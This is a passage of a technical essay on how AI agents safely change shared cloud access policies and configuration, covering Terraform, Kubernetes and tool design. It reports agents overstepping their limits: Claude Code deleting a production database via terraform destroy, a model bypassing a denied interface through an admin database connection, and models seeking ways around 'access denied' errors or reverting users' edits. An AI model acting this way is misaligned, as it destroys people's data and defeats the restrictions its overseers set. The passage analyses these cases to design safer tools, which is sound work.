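| `google_project_iam_binding` | All members of one role | Regains access | Loses access | Keeps the other role |
| `google_project_iam_member` | Only cy's membership | Stays out | Keeps access | Keeps the other role |

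Google's *IAM policy for projects* states these differences. The first resource "replaces any existing policy already attached", the second preserves other roles, and the third also preserves the role's other members. Pulumi (2026), a competing tool, offers the same three resources under slightly different names.

The resources have similar names, so it is easy to choose the wrong one. An agent that has to give a single program a role could pick the first resource and list only that program. Applying the file would then remove everyone else's access to the project, including the administrators'.

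Google Cloud calls the first two resources authoritative, meaning Terraform's files alone determine who has access. OpenFabr's *IAM policy for projects*, a copy of the documentation for another tool, also warns against combining the whole-policy resource with the narrower ones. If one file declares the whole policy without cy and another declares cy's membership, applying the first removes cy and applying the second adds cy back.

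Even the narrowest resource, `google_project_iam_member`, can restore dee's membership. If the file has a separate entry of this type for dee, Terraform finds that the membership is missing and grants it again. The resource protects only entries that aren't in the file.

### The state file

Terraform also keeps a state file, which records the resources it manages and their attributes, such as the ID of each machine. It needs this record to match each configuration entry to a real object and to detect when somebody has deleted an entry.

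Suppose the configuration has a separate entry for each member. To revoke dee's access, the agent deletes dee's entry. Terraform finds dee in the state file but not in the configuration, and removes the membership. If the state file is missing, Terraform has no record of managing dee's access, so dee keeps it. Missing state can also cause Terraform to create a second copy of everything that already exists.

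The state file can become wrong without anyone editing it. HashiCorp describes a run that deleted and recreated a resource but failed before uploading the final state. The resource existed, but the state file no longer listed it, and somebody had to import it by hand. According to IBM's *v1.1.0/v1.1.1 Bug*, two versions of Terraform could save an empty state file and report success.

Terraform locks the state during a run so that two users can't write it at the same time. A command-line option turns the lock off, but HashiCorp advises against using it. The lock covers only the state file, so a script that calls Google's API directly, or another team's Terraform project with its own state, can still change the same policy.

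*Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how this limit can affect agents. One agent has to delete a virtual machine permanently, while another has to replace it by deleting and recreating it. If the replacing agent deletes the machine first, the other agent's deletion fails. That agent keeps retrying until the new machine appears, then deletes it. If the other agent deletes the machine first, the replacing agent recreates it. The order of the requests therefore determines which agent's work is undone.

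Li and colleagues also tested six operations on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Two of them added different subnets to the same network at once, and Azure accepted one and rejected the other with status 409 because both changed the parent network. Their own system, CloudWeaver, sits between the agents and the cloud and holds back operations that would conflict. It completed all six in 25.6 seconds, compared with 33.0 seconds for running them one at a time. This was a single small trial, but it shows that changes to separate resources can still conflict.

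### Plans and stale plans

The command `terraform plan` shows what Terraform would do without doing it, and `terraform apply` makes the changes. If the process has revoked dee before the agent runs the first command, the plan for the role looks roughly like this:

```
~ members = [
    + "user:cy@example.com",
    + "user:dee@example.com",
      # (2 unchanged elements hidden)
  ]
```

The task was to add one person, but the plan adds two, so the agent or a reviewer can notice dee's name and stop. Ordinary read-modify-write gives no such warning.

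An agent can save a Terraform plan and apply it later, for instance after a person has approved it. A reply in the forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"* explains that each saved state has a serial number, which goes up with every new version, and a lineage, an identifier that stays the same throughout its history. Terraform copies both into the plan and, as a kind of version check, applies the plan only if they match the latest state.

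This protects against other Terraform runs, but not against direct changes:

| Time | Event | Members on the server | State's serial number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Agent saves a plan that adds cy | ana, bo, dee | 12 |
| 10:02 | Process revokes dee directly with Google | ana, bo | 12 |
| 10:05 | Agent applies the saved plan | ana, bo, dee, cy | 13 |

The serial number is still 12 at 10:05, so the check passes. The plan the reviewer approved listed only cy as an addition, because dee was still a member at 10:00. If another Terraform run using the same state had removed dee, the serial number would have been 13 by then, and Terraform would have rejected the plan.

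When teams store the state on HashiCorp's servers, the servers also reject any upload whose serial number isn't higher than the current one. HashiCorp says users can resolve this error by pushing a new state with a higher number. An agent that does this without first getting the latest state could put a new number on an old file. This is the same mistake as sending an outdated access policy with a fresh version token, but here it makes Terraform lose track of real resources.

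#### What reviewers can miss in a plan

A plan is useful only if someone notices the dangerous change in it. Terraform lists a new label and an open firewall in the same way, so Bhagvanthakur (2026), in *Demo*, presents tfdrift, a tool that sorts the changes in a plan by severity. In a test environment on Amazon's cloud, Bhagvanthakur made 62 changes outside Terraform, of which 8 affected security and 34 were routine automatic scaling.

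Showing only the two highest levels of severity cut the list from 62 changes to 17 and kept 7 of the 8 security changes. The paper gives this as 94%, although 7 of 8 is 88%. Access rules are in the highest level, so the filter would show dee's return. But because the filter hid one of the eight security changes, it is better for deciding which changes to read first than which to skip.

Plans can also leave out changes that somebody made outside Terraform. IBM explains that newer versions report these changes only if they relate to something Terraform is about to modify. This makes plans shorter, but a plan that lists no outside changes doesn't prove there were none.

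### Drift

If the process revokes dee directly and the configuration still lists dee, Terraform treats the revocation as drift from the desired state, and the next apply reverses it. This is a lost update in which the configuration file is the outdated copy. The gap between read and write runs from the last update of the list to the next Terraform run, so it can last for months. The person or agent who runs Terraform may be changing something unrelated.

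The reversal is useful when the direct change was a mistake or an attack. If somebody secretly adds an account to a role that Terraform controls, the next apply removes it. But Terraform can't distinguish that change from a legitimate one. Yang, Guan and colleagues list common reasons for legitimate direct changes, including emergency repairs, experiments with performance settings, and temporary logging during debugging. Terraform doesn't detect new resources created outside it, because they aren't in its state.

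NSync updates the infrastructure-as-code configuration to match changes made outside it. Cloud providers log every request that modifies a resource, whichever tool sent it. NSync uses a language model to infer from this log what somebody meant to change and edit the configuration accordingly. NSync then checks the result without applying anything.

To test it, the researchers created 372 cases of drift in five Terraform projects with between 47 and 1,930 resources. They counted an edit as correct if Terraform then found no difference between the new configuration and the live settings. All the agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025:

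| Agent | Correct on one attempt | Correct at least once in three |
|---|---|---|
| General file and command-line tools | 49% | 71% |
| NSync without notes from earlier cases | 76% | 95% |
| NSync | 80% | 97% |

The general agent's context filled up with long plans, and it sometimes concluded that it should apply the existing configuration, which would have undone the changes it was supposed to record. In the running example, an agent that made this mistake would undo the drift by giving dee access again.

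Much of NSync's advantage came from a tool that shows the model only the resources that have drifted. On one project, removing this tool cut the three-attempt score from 98% to 60%. However, the test assumes that every outside change should stay. If an attacker created an account, an agent following this rule would add the account to the official configuration.

### Field ownership in Kubernetes

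Kubernetes lets several writers share a desired state. Kubernetes' *Server-Side Apply* says that each writer sends a partial object with only the fields it manages, along with a name that identifies the writer. The server records which writer owns which field.

Suppose an automatic scaler has set the number of copies of a program to 8, and an agent applies a file that says 3. The server rejects the request because the scaler owns that field. The agent then has three options:

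- **Force the change.** The server sets the value to 3, makes the agent the owner and removes the field from the scaler's record.
- **Leave the field out.** The value stays at 8, and the agent gives up any claim to it.
- **Accept the current value.** The agent changes its own file to 8, and both writers own the field.

Unlike a version check on the whole object, field ownership rejects the agent's write only when it would change a field someone else owns. It also lets the agent write without reading the object first.

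Forcing removes this protection. Kubernetes recommends forcing for controllers, which often can't resolve a conflict and whose values should take precedence on the objects they manage. An agent, however, can use it to quickly clear an error without finding out why another writer chose a different value. On the Kubernetes blog, a developer complained that `kubectl`, the standard command-line tool, can force either all the conflicting fields or none (Kubernetes, 2022). An agent that needs to override one field should therefore send a file with only that field, under a separate name.

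The separate name matters because leaving a setting out of an apply, unlike leaving it out of a patch, can change it. If the writer applied that setting last time and no other writer owns it, the server deletes it or resets it to a default. An agent that removes the number of copies from its file before the scaler has taken ownership can therefore reduce a running program to a single copy.

This rule can also cause lost updates between agents, because `kubectl` gives every user the name "kubectl" by default. Suppose the access policy is a Kubernetes object whose members form a set, so that different writers can own different entries. One agent applies a file that lists only cy, and another then applies a file that lists only eli. If both use the default name, the server treats them as one writer that has dropped cy from its list, and removes cy. If they use different names, both members stay.

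The result also depends on how the object's designer defined the list. Kubernetes treats lists in custom objects as single units unless the designer specifies otherwise. One writer then owns the whole list, and an agent that forces its version replaces the whole list, overwriting any recent revocation.

Even with a set, ownership doesn't protect a deletion. If the process removes dee, there is no entry left to own, so an agent that applies its old list of ana, bo, dee and cy adds dee back without a conflict. Like an advisory lock, field ownership restrains only the writers who use it, because ordinary updates overwrite other writers' fields without causing a conflict.

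### Changes through a repository

Many teams keep the desired state in Git, which records every version of a set of files. In GitOps, a program monitors the Git repository and applies whatever is on its main branch. An agent edits a separate branch and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the edit into the main branch. Nothing changes on the server until somebody accepts the proposal.

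Merging handles simultaneous edits better than replacing the whole file, because Git compares both versions with their last common version. If the agent's branch has added cy and the main branch has removed dee since then, Git can identify one addition and one deletion and apply both, even though the agent's branch still lists dee. If the two edits are on neighbouring lines, Git reports a conflict instead of merging, and the agent can still restore dee by resolving the conflict in favour of its own version of the file.

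However, Git compares text, not the reasons for a change. If Cy may have access only while Dee does, one branch can add Cy while another removes Dee from a different part of the file, and Git will merge the two without a conflict. The process that revokes Dee's access also has to go through the repository, because if it changes the server directly, the program that watches the repository will restore that access.

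An agent's edit can go wrong before it reaches the reviewer. Davineni had Claude Sonnet 5 write 415 edits to Kubernetes files as diffs, the format in which Git displays changes. A strict tool could apply only 2.7% of them, mostly because the line numbers were wrong. The Unix program `patch`, set to tolerate mismatches, applied 96.4%, but it put 14% of all the edits in the wrong place without reporting an error. Typically, it changed the processor limit of a neighbouring program whose settings looked the same.

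A reviewer who sees one changed line with the right new value could easily miss that it belongs to the wrong program. Davineni's own tool avoids such misplaced edits because the model only specifies the change, and ordinary code finds where to make it. The tool opens a pull request but has no function to merge it, so a person has to.

### How well agents write infrastructure code

The early results were poor for changes to existing systems. Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents*, compared four ways for an agent to manage virtual machines on Azure. The agents used models from the GPT-4 family, and these were their success rates:

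| Interface | Creating machines | Changing them | Monitoring them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python library | 67% | 67% | 80% |
| Command line | 100% | 67% | 80% |
| Terraform | 100% | 33% | 40% |
| Web console | 33% | 67% | 100% |

The Terraform agent did badly at changes partly because the state file didn't fit into the model's context. It did better than the other agents at one kind of change, deleting and recreating a machine, where it had to edit only one value and Terraform carried out the steps. Only three tasks involved changes, and newer models can read much longer files, so the 33% result is weak evidence about current agents.

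*SWE-InfraBench* (Tarasova, Balp-Straffon and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks in which a model had to extend existing infrastructure code. The code was written with Amazon's CDK, which generates a description of the desired state from a program in an ordinary language such as Python. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best. It got 34% of the tasks fully correct, although it passed 53% of the individual tests. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so these scores are out of date too.

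In *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026) examined 349,156 GitHub pull requests from January 2025 to May 2026. Agents contributed to fewer than 100 a month in the first months and to 8,057 in May 2026, about 23% of that month's total.

Some of these requests openly come from an agent. In others, a person or an ordinary bot opened the request, but the commits contain traces of an agent, such as a line that credits Claude Code:

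| | No trace of an agent | Undisclosed agent | Disclosed agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median lines changed | 71 | 302 | 247 |
| Merged | 78.9% | 87.4% | 76.3% |
| Merged, compared with people's requests in the same repository | – | 4.0 points less | 10.4 points less |
| Gave somebody or something more access | 9.8% | 14.2% | 9.5% |

The high overall acceptance rate for undisclosed agents reflects where people use them, since those repositories also accept more of people's own requests. The difference in how often requests expanded access could be due to labeling errors, since a language model assigned the labels and people checked a sample. The clearest difference is that a typical agent's request is about four times as long as a person's, and a reviewer can more easily miss an unwanted permission among 300 lines than among 70.

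Barrak and colleagues also checked agents' and people's requests from the same repositories for decisions that tend to waste resources or cause trouble later. Agents introduced at least one such decision in 10.4% of requests and people in 10.3%. The most common was a Terraform configuration that didn't store its state in a shared place, which appeared in 7.7% of agents' requests and 7.6% of people's. These figures don't show whether the changes worked, but they give no sign that agents are more careless than people about where they store state.

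### The DataTalks.Club deletion

A state file on one person's computer was central to the best-known accident involving an agent and Terraform. On February 26, 2026, Claude Code deleted the live systems of DataTalks.Club, which offers data engineering courses. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, describes it in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*.

Grigorev wanted to move another website to Amazon's cloud. To save perhaps $5–10 a month, he added it to the Terraform project that already managed the course platform, although Claude recommended keeping the two apart. The deletion then took about an hour:

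1. Grigorev had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. When Claude ran Terraform on the new one, Terraform had no record of any existing systems and began to create everything again.
2. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and cancelled the run, but Terraform had already created some of them. He told Claude to find and delete only these duplicates, using Amazon's command-line tool.
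3. Meanwhile, he copied the Terraform folder from the old computer, so that Claude could compare the duplicates with the original resources. Claude unpacked the archive, which replaced the current state file with the older one. Grigorev didn't notice.
4. Claude was unable to finish the deletion with Amazon's tool and announced that it would use `terraform destroy`, because Terraform had created the duplicates. Grigorev found this logical and let it continue.

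According to HashiCorp's *Destroy infrastructure*, this command destroys every resource in the project's state. Before step 3, it would have deleted the duplicates, but afterwards the state listed the course platform, so Terraform deleted the database, the network and the servers. The database held two and a half years of students' work, including one table with 1,943,200 rows, and its automatic backups disappeared with it. Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it 24 hours later.

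The deletion happened because an old copy of the Terraform state file replaced the current one. The old copy accurately described the live systems, so `terraform destroy` worked as designed but deleted the wrong resources. Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a setup mistake on the new laptop, but the missing state file explains only the duplicates. If it had stayed missing, `terraform destroy` would have had no record of the course platform.

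In step 2, Terraform's preview of new resources alerted Grigorev that something was wrong. A preview of `terraform destroy` would have listed the live database, but according to Grigorev's timeline, the deletion ran with automatic approval. Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, a later interview, says that Claude Code was in a mode that skips requests for permission.

Grigorev now keeps the state in Amazon's storage, so it no longer depends on one computer. He has also turned on protection against deletion and keeps backups that Terraform doesn't manage. He no longer lets agents run Terraform commands. He reviews every plan and runs the commands himself.

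### Previews against reach

The accident shows how much a single Terraform command can affect. With Amazon's own tool, Claude had to name each thing it wanted to delete, and when it couldn't finish, the damage went no further. Claude didn't have to name anything to run `terraform destroy`. The whole-policy resource poses a similar risk on a smaller scale, because it can remove people whom neither the agent nor its instructions mentioned.

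For the access policy, which resource the agent declares matters more than whether it uses Terraform or a direct call. Declaring only cy's membership changes nothing else in the policy, and a reviewer can confirm that from the plan. Declaring the whole policy in a file can be worse than an ordinary read-modify-write with a version check, because the file may be months old and nothing checks whether the live policy is newer.

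The benefit of a preview also depends on who reads it and when. If the agent plans and applies without a pause, the protection depends on how well the agent checks the plan. A person who has to approve the plan first may catch an unexpected name or a deleted database, but direct changes made while the plan awaits approval can make it wrong. Making a new plan just before applying it, and stopping if it differs from the approved one, limits this risk to the few seconds between the last read and the write.

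Dividing a large project into smaller ones with separate state files limits what one command can destroy. If Grigorev had followed Claude's advice, the new website would have had its own state, without the course database in it. But each state file has its own lock and serial number, so Terraform no longer coordinates changes across the projects. If two projects use the authoritative resource to declare members of the same role, each will remove the members that only the other lists.

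## How should an agent's tools offer these operations?

An agent can use a patch or a version check only if one of its tools offers it. A cloud service may support both, but if the agent's only tool is "write file", the agent will rewrite whole files. Whoever builds the tools therefore decides how much of each change the model has to get right and how much ordinary code handles.

### Three tools for one policy

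A developer who wants an agent to maintain the access policy could offer any of these tools:

```
set_policy(document)
patch_policy(change, version)
add_member(name)
```

With the first, the agent sends the entire policy. With the second, it sends a change and the version it read. With the third, it sends only a name, and the tool's code runs the kind of retry loop that Google Cloud recommends.

| | `set_policy` | `patch_policy` | `add_member` |
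|---|---|---|---|
| What the model must get right | Every entry, and whether its copy is current | The change itself, and the response to a rejection | The name |
| What ordinary code can guarantee | The document is valid | Other entries stay the same, and the write fails if the policy has changed | The write adds one member to the current policy and changes nothing else |
| What the agent can't do | Nothing | Make changes that the patch format can't express | Remove people, change roles or set expiry dates |

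If another process revokes dee's access while the agent is working, `set_policy` restores it. `patch_policy` rejects the write, and a careless retry does less harm than it would with a whole document. Even if the agent attaches the new version number to an old patch that only adds cy, dee's access stays revoked. With `add_member`, the code handles the conflict so the model doesn't have to.

A narrow tool can still add the wrong person, but its code can look the name up in the staff directory, or check that a contractor's supervisor is on the list, and repeat these checks on every retry. `set_policy` could run checks too, but it would have to infer the intended change by comparing two documents, and if the agent's copy is old and still lists dee, that looks like a deliberate addition.

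The main drawback of narrow tools is that they are less flexible. The agent soon needs `remove_member` and `set_expiry` as well, and every tool's description takes up space in the model's context. CoAgent's generated tools suggest that developers needn't write all of them by hand. `add_member`, like the fused tools in TOCTOU-Bench, also works only if the model has nothing to decide between the read and the write. A reasonable compromise is to offer narrow tools for common changes and a patch tool for the rest, and to require a person's approval for replacing the whole policy.

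Separate tools make permission rules easier to write. In Claude Code, these rules refer to tools by their exact names, according to Anthropic's *Tools reference*. A team could let the agent call `add_member` freely but make it ask before calling `set_policy`. A rule that allows "write file" would permit both kinds of change.

These limits fail if the agent can bypass the tool. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulated task in which a user asked the model to add fake users to a test workspace. The normal interface for memberships denied access, so the model used an administrative connection to create the users directly in the database. To prevent this, the developer has to give the tool permission to change the policy and withhold that permission from the agent's command line.

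### OpenClaw's configuration commands

*Config RPC (programmatic updates)* describes how OpenClaw, the agent with the faulty file locks, reads and changes its own settings. `config.get` returns the settings and a hash, a short fingerprint of their contents. `config.patch` changes part of the configuration with a merge patch, and `config.apply` replaces all of it. Once a configuration file exists, both require the hash from the last read, called `baseHash`. An agent that leaves it out gets an error, whereas Google Cloud would overwrite the policy without checking whether it had changed.

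Merge patches replace most lists as a whole, so OpenClaw rejects a patch that would remove entries from a list unless the request names that exact list in a field called `replacePaths`. Naming a larger section that contains the list isn't enough. This guards against an agent deleting the rest of an allowlist because it received a shortened copy of the settings.

The safeguard catches writes that drop entries, but it doesn't catch those that restore removed ones. Suppose the current list is ana and bo, and the agent sends its old list of ana, bo, dee and cy. This removes nobody, so `replacePaths` doesn't apply. The hash check rejects the write, but if the agent resends the old list with a fresh hash, dee regains access. Lists whose items have stable IDs are safer, because OpenClaw merges them item by item and the agent can send only the new item.

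After a successful patch, OpenClaw returns `changedPaths`, a list of the settings that changed. It contains no values, so it doesn't reveal passwords. An agent that meant to change one setting and gets back five paths has a clear sign that something went wrong.

### Edit tools that check whether a file has changed

Coding agents' edit tools can include a similar check for files. According to *Why Claude Code's Edit Tool Doesn't Mangle Your Files*, an independent analysis by finisky, Claude Code compares when a file was last modified with when the model last read it. It does this twice, and the first comparison prevents it from asking the user to approve an edit that is already out of date.

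ZeroClaw, another agent, compares the settings file on disk with the copy in its memory. If they differ, its configuration interface returns status 409 and the error `config_changed_externally`. This check detects outside edits like those that Transmission overwrites when it exits. The interface accepts JSON Patch but rejects `test` operations on secrets, which an agent could otherwise use to check password guesses.

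A freshness check helps only if the agent rereads the file when the check fails. Agents sometimes repeat the failed edit instead, in bad cases hundreds of times within minutes. The tool could avoid this by returning the current text along with the error. The check also covers only edits that go through the tool, so a shell command that overwrites the file bypasses it.

Developers who build their own agents may have to add the check themselves. Anthropic's *Text editor tool* gives the model a standard way to request an edit, but the developer's software carries it out. The example request on that page limits the model's view of a file to 10,000 characters. That limit is fairly safe when the model replaces one passage, but not when it rewrites the whole file.

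### Labels on tools

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to other software. It lets developers label a tool as read-only, destructive or idempotent. A tool labeled destructive may change or delete things as well as add them. Software that runs an agent can use the labels to decide when to ask the user for permission.

The labels are only hints and don't enforce anything. A tool labeled read-only can still delete a policy if its code does so. The protocol includes a warning against trusting labels from an untrusted server.

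Accurate labels can mislead too. `set_policy` and `add_member` are both correctly labeled idempotent, but an automatic retry of either can still undo a change made after the first call. None of these three labels shows whether a tool checks the version before it writes.

### Checks before and after the write

A preview, like Terraform's plan, shows what a write would change. When the task is to add Cy, the preview should show one new name, so it would be easy to notice if the write also restored dee or mistyped bo's address. Ordinary code should generate the preview from the live policy, since a model's summary may describe the intended change rather than what the write would actually do. The tool should tie approval to the version of the policy used for the preview, so that nobody can apply a stale one.

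Validation catches malformed settings, such as a misspelled key or text where a number belongs. OpenClaw won't start its central process if the configuration contains an unknown key or an invalid value. Refusing to start is safer than continuing with empty settings, as pi did, but a bad edit can take the agent offline until somebody repairs the file. A tool that validates before saving avoids that outage, but it won't catch an outdated member list, because a policy that includes dee is valid.

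Reading a setting back after writing it catches writes that didn't take effect or that the server altered. Reading only the file may not be enough, since a program can keep using old settings from memory. For changes that don't need a restart, OpenClaw's `config.patch` and `config.apply` commands wait until the running program uses the new settings, while `config.set` confirms only that OpenClaw has saved them.

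If OpenClaw saves a change but can't apply it, the error can include the hash of the saved version. Repeating the same patch may then do nothing, because the file already contains the new value. An agent that treats "nothing to change" as success would stop while the program still used the old settings.

A backup limits the damage from mistakes that pass every other check. Someone has to test the restore, because a backup may be incomplete, unreadable or deleted along with the original, as happened at DataTalks.Club. ZeroClaw restores the old file automatically if the program can't reload after a save. But restoring a whole backup can bring dee back, so the tool should compare the backup with the current policy and restore only the damaged entries.

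A team can also send all changes through one process that applies them in order. This prevents overlapping writes, but each request has to specify a change, not a whole document. If requests contain whole documents, the process will remove dee and then install the agent's old list, which still includes dee. Only this process should be able to write to the policy, and the team needs a plan for making urgent changes when it is down.

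### Does training make models more careful?

OpenAI has trained its models to leave other people's edits alone. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that earlier coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's edits. During training, OpenAI therefore had a second model play a user who made conflicting edits while the agent worked, and rewarded the agent for not reverting them. OpenAI also added instructions to its Codex command-line tool for the agent to ask the user about such conflicts before continuing.

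It then tested whether models preserve a user's changes. The first column of scores comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), and the other two come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). A perfect score is 1:

| Model | Avoided destructive actions, April 2026 | Avoided overwriting, July 2026 | Also completed the task correctly, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | – | – |
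| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.86 | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | – | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | 0.73 | 0.32 |

The new training probably contributed to the rise from 0.76 to 0.88, although the two models may also differ in other ways. GPT-5.6 Sol's slightly lower score doesn't necessarily mean that progress stopped, because OpenAI had given earlier models extra instructions to be cautious and trained the GPT-5.6 models to do without them.

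The last column matters because an agent can avoid overwriting anything by doing nothing. If both July scores come from the same runs, Sol left the user's data alone but failed to complete the task correctly in 39% of them. It overwrote something in another 17%. OpenAI planted the conflicting changes, so these figures don't measure how often the model overwrites people's work in ordinary use.

A harder test required the agent to undo its own changes after a long session while keeping the user's. GPT-5.3-Codex preserved the user's work in only 8% of cases, compared with 18% for its predecessor, even though it did better on the main test. Rewarding the model for not reverting a user's edits apparently didn't teach it to tell those edits from its own. OpenAI later trained for this directly, and GPT-5.5 preserved the user's work in 57% of cases and undid exactly the right changes in 52%.

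OpenAI reports a different test for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, using simulated workplace applications. The rate of destructive actions fell from 2.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.0% for Astra, and the rate of actions that weakened security fell from 8.1% to 0.0%. Instructions about when to ask for confirmation also reduced Sol's rate of destructive actions to 0.0%, without a change to the model.

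OpenAI also tested dots, its always-on agents built on Astra, by changing their permissions or the scope of a task partway through. The agents responded correctly in 45 of 49 cases, including all 17 in which a permission explicitly changed. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. An agent that failed 16% of the time would still pass all 17 about one time in twenty.

The overwrite scores measure whether a model respects changes in its working environment. They don't separately measure cases where another process changes a cloud policy after the model's last read, or round-trip damage such as a lost comment or a mistyped address.

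### Can capable models manage without narrow tools?

Some developers may prefer to give a capable model the raw interface and rely on it to be careful. Such a model can write its own script to read the policy, add cy and write it back with the version token. It can also handle requests that nobody built a tool for, and the team has less code to maintain. The improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra makes this approach more plausible than it was a year ago.

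Occasional mistakes can do serious damage when an agent's tools let it change anything. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 deleted users' entire home folders in a handful of cases. The users had given it full access without a sandbox, which limits what an agent can reach. The model had tried to redefine `$HOME`, the variable that holds the folder's location, for temporary use. OpenAI called this an honest mistake. A tool that could change only the settings needed for the task would have prevented the deletions.

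A raw interface also relies on the model to respond properly when a check blocks a write. OpenAI tested what models do after an error such as "access denied", where the right response is to respect the restriction. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. The situations were mostly low-stakes. A version conflict is different because the agent should reread and try again, but deleting the version token to get a write accepted is a similar shortcut. A tool that always sends the token removes that option.

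Better models weaken the case for narrow tools when the main risk is a typing error or a badly written script. The version check is still necessary, because only the server can confirm at the moment of writing that the policy hasn't changed since the agent read it. For a routine change like adding Cy, the agent loses almost nothing it needs by using `add_member`. A raw interface makes more sense for rare changes, if the server requires a version token and somebody reviews the diff before the write.
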